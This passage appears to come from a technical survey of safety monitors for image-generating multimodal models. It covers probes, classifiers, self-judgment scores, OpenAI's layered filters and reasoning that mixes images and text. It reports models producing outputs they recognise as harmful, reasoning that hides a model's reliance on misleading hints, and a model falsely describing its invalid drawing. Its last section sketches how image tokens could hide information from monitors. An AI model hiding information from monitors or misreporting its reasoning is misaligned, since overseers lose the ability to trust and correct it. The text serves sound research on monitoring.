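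Probes can also run while a model generates its reply. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports that a signal read at this stage separated harmful from harmless outputs under attacks that used images. The tests used LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4V, which all take images as continuous vectors.

No one appears to have published a probe for harmful images on Chameleon, Emu3, Tar or LongCat-Next. The closest evidence is a footnote by Rando and colleagues, who say without giving details that they could not find a refusal direction in Chameleon-7B when they used image inputs. Chameleon refuses nearly every harmful request that comes with a picture, so they may have had too few answered requests to compare with the refused ones.

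Choosing a layer by its U score could be difficult in Chameleon too. Its image and text vectors are far apart in every layer, which makes matching pairs hard to distinguish from other pairs. However, a probe could use the end-of-image marker alone instead of averaging over 1,024 image tokens.

### Separate safety classifiers

A separate safety classifier classifies the text or picture itself, so it doesn't need access to the model it protects. Because every generated image has to be converted to pixels before a user can see it, the classifier works the same way whether the image came from discrete tokens or from diffusion.

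*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier of this kind, unrelated to Verma's probe despite the name. The classifier builds on Qwen2.5-Omni, which is not a shared-token model, and handles text, images, video and audio. For each input it gives a verdict, the categories of harm and a written explanation.

To find out whether safety training carries over, Zhu and colleagues trained versions that left out one kind of content and then tested them on it. They measured F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags):

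F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Content | F1, included in training | F1, left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Average as published | 81.8 | 79.4 |

The published averages leave out audio. With audio included, they are 77.5 and 75.8, so the gap is still about two points. The F1 and accuracy scores for text may also be swapped, since the full 7-billion-parameter classifier is listed with an F1 of only 77.2 and an accuracy of 88.0. The drop is about three points either way.

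Without safety training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni had an F1 of 56.3 on image benchmarks. Safety training without images raised this to 76.8, so most of the improvement seems to have come from other kinds of content. But that training still included harmful videos, which are series of images. Zhu and colleagues would have had to leave out both images and videos to show that training on text carries over to images.

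Audio is the exception. The classifier did slightly better on it without audio training. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the version trained without text, which counts toward the "included" score for audio and lowers it because it did worse on a test made by converting written requests into speech. This suggests that written examples helped the classifier judge the same content when spoken. It gives no similar evidence for pictures, which rarely have such an exact written equivalent.

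A classifier also has to match the kind of input it receives. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta built to check conversations that include images, had an F1 of 0 when Zhu and colleagues gave it images alone. It labeled them all safe, but its accuracy was still 64.2% because most of the images were harmless. Leaving out the instructions also caused errors in Uni-SafeBench, where the judge flagged fewer than half as many of Gemini's edits when it saw only the results.

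Shared-token models allow an extra check on uploaded images, in which a monitor decodes the image tokens and compares the result with the original picture. The decoded image shows roughly what information the language model received. In the examples from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, this check would have helped against attacks on the tokenizer alone, but not against attacks through the whole model.

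Checking a generated image's tokens can't replace checking its pixels. Tar's de-tokenizer, for example, adds details that the tokens don't specify, and any of those details could matter for safety.

### Models judging their own outputs

A model that both reads and draws images can also judge its own work. In UniSAFE, Lee and colleagues asked each model whether its output was unsafe and compared the answer with an outside judge's verdict. For output j, let Rⱼ be 1 if the outside judge considers it unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let Sⱼ be the model's own verdict. The Self-Awareness Score is the share of outputs on which the two agree:

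SAS = (1/N) Σ 1[Rⱼ = Sⱼ]

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Lee and colleagues report the result on a scale of 0 to 100. Most of the leading models scored around 60 and also had high average risk ratings. Lee and colleagues conclude that some models recognize harmful content but produce it anyway.

The score measures how often a model agrees with the outside judge, not how much harm it detects. Suppose the judge considers 40 of 100 outputs unsafe. A model that calls every output safe detects none of the unsafe ones but still scores 60, because it agrees with the judge on the other 60. A model that correctly flags 30 of the unsafe outputs but wrongly flags 30 of the safe ones also scores 60, even though it detects three quarters of the unsafe outputs.

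When a model produces a lot of harmful output, though, a score of 60 does imply some recognition. Bagel's attack success rate averages 54% across the six UniSAFE tasks it supports. If its score is 60, it disagrees with the judge on 40% of outputs. Even if every disagreement were about a harmful output, at least 54 − 40 = 14% of all outputs would be harmful ones that Bagel recognized as unsafe. Bagel would therefore have produced about a quarter of its harmful outputs despite recognizing them as unsafe.

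A score of 60 still doesn't make Bagel a good monitor, since it would score 54 by calling every output unsafe. GPT-5's result is hard to interpret, because it had the lowest risk but a low Self-Awareness Score. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-5 is worse at recognizing harm than at avoiding it. But its score could also be low because it is stricter than the outside judges, or because it calls an exchange unsafe based on the request even when it has refused.

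In the UniSAFE benchmark, each model judged its output after producing it. An operator could ask the model for the same judgment before showing a picture to the user, and block the picture if the model judges it unsafe. Shared tokens would make this simpler, because the model could reread the tokens it has just written. By contrast, *Twins* (2026) points out that Bagel has to encode its own pictures again before it can read them. UniSAFE doesn't include Chameleon, Emu3, Tar or LongCat-Next, so its results don't show how well those models would judge their own images.

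### OpenAI's layers

Commercial image systems combine several monitors. OpenAI describes the following layers in its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, dated September 8, 2026:

- A language model checks each request against OpenAI's policies before it reaches the image model, and refuses those that break them.
- A separate reasoning model checks all the text and images that go into the image generator. It considers them together, to catch harmful edits.
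- The same reasoning model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.
- For biological risks, automated systems and human reviewers also look for misuse in past conversations, and OpenAI may suspend accounts.

All these layers read text and pictures, so they don't depend on whether the image model uses discrete tokens.

Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, showed an unsafe picture in about 1% of adversarial tests, but results differed widely between categories. OpenAI's reported percentages imply that the system blocked 172 attempts involving sexual content and showed one unsafe picture, while for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing it blocked 25 and showed seven. If every blocked attempt would otherwise have led to an unsafe picture, the monitors stopped over 99% of the sexual content but only 78% of the wrongdoing. Nudity is usually obvious in a picture, while a diagram or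 forged document may look harmless until someone considers its purpose.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 includes a table showing what share of pictures that broke the company's policies each layer would have caught.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Caught from the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught from the picture | 87.3% | 76.9% |
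| Caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |

The picture check caught more than the prompt check in both modes. The difference was much larger in thinking mode, where the picture check caught 184 pictures that the prompt check had missed, or 40% of the total. In standard mode, it caught 129 such pictures, or 19%. The thinking model already turns many harmful requests into safe pictures, so the remaining violations probably come from less obvious requests.

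The layers also seem to make largely separate mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would miss 12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9% of the violating pictures in standard mode and 23.1% × 52.2% = 12.1% in thinking mode. The actual rates were 3.9% and 12.5%. Checking the prompt and the picture separately therefore works almost as well as two independent monitors of the same quality would.

Extra safety layers can also block acceptable requests, as chat refusals did for GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025. OpenAI measured this trade-off on three sets of prompts, using the share of outputs that didn't break its policies and the share of acceptable requests that the system didn't refuse.

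| Test prompts | Safe output, filters only | Safe output, with chat refusals | Avoiding over-refusal, filters only | Avoiding over-refusal, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers' attacks | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Machine-written attacks | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On both sets of attacks, chat refusals lowered the score for avoiding over-refusal by much more than they raised the safe-output score. On prompts that reflected real use, each score changed by only 0.3 points. The extra over-refusals therefore occurred mainly in tests designed to probe the limits of the policy, and ordinary users would rarely have noticed them. Oddly, the safe-output score was lowest for the real-world prompts, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

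### Reasoning that contains images

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of harmful plans or cheating. Models can also put reasoning in images, where a monitor that reads only text would miss it. For example, to test Images 2.5's knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI told the model to draw a picture containing a reasoning scratchpad and a final answer, and graded only the answer.

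Written reasoning about images is already an incomplete guide to how a model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 18 adapter-based models from the Qwen and InternVL families. They gave the models each math problem as an image, along with a text hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints consistently influenced the answers, even though the image contained everything needed to solve the problem. Models trained to reason mentioned the hint more often than the others, but their long explanations could still appear to rely on the image when the answer followed the hint.

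A picture that appears during reasoning may not affect the answer either. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) notes that in many systems that "think with images", these pictures are only enlarged parts of the user's upload. In *See2Think* (2026), Yan, Yan and colleagues let models request changes to an image, such as a drawn line or a highlighted object, which a separate program then made. They replaced the results with plausible but wrong pictures, which should have lowered a model's accuracy if it relied on them.

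With the wrong pictures in their reasoning, GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL were less accurate on questions about 3D scenes, falling from 64% to 50% on average. Over all 12 kinds of task, the models lost between 0.9 and 4.5 points. GPT-5.5 did better on geometry with the wrong pictures, at 55% compared with 46%. A monitor therefore can't assume that a model used a picture just because it appears in the reasoning. Qwen3-VL reads images as continuous vectors, and the companies behind the other three models haven't disclosed how theirs read images.

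When a model generates images itself, its text and images can contradict each other. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Bagel, which reads images as continuous vectors and generates them by diffusion. In one example, the model planned a route through a maze in words, then drew a different route that went through walls. It then described its drawing as a valid path that hit no walls. A monitor reading only the text would have seen a consistent, confident account. To catch the mistake, it would have had to compare the drawing with both the written plan and the later description.

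Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Bagel to notice such errors by inserting wrong pictures into examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on mazes rose from 10% to 67%, but the training also included thousands of mazes, so better checking is probably not the only reason.

No one appears to have tested a monitor on reasoning that mixes images and text in a shared-token model. The shared sequence would help a monitor because it records the exact image tokens that later text depends on, and the monitor can decode them into a picture. But the picture may not show everything the tokens encode. Suppose that at each of the 4,096 positions in an Emu3 image, the model could choose between two codes that produce almost the same patch. Those choices could carry 4,096 bits, enough for about 500 characters of text, without visibly changing the picture. Watermarking methods already hide a signal in the choice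 of image tokens, but there is no evidence that any model stores information this way for its own later use.

Researchers could test for such hidden information by decoding a generated image into pixels, turning the pixels back into tokens, and letting the model continue from the new tokens. The round trip would probably change many tokens, as it did in Taming. If the model's conclusions changed more often than they do when it repeats the same reasoning, the original tokens probably carried information that the picture did not preserve.
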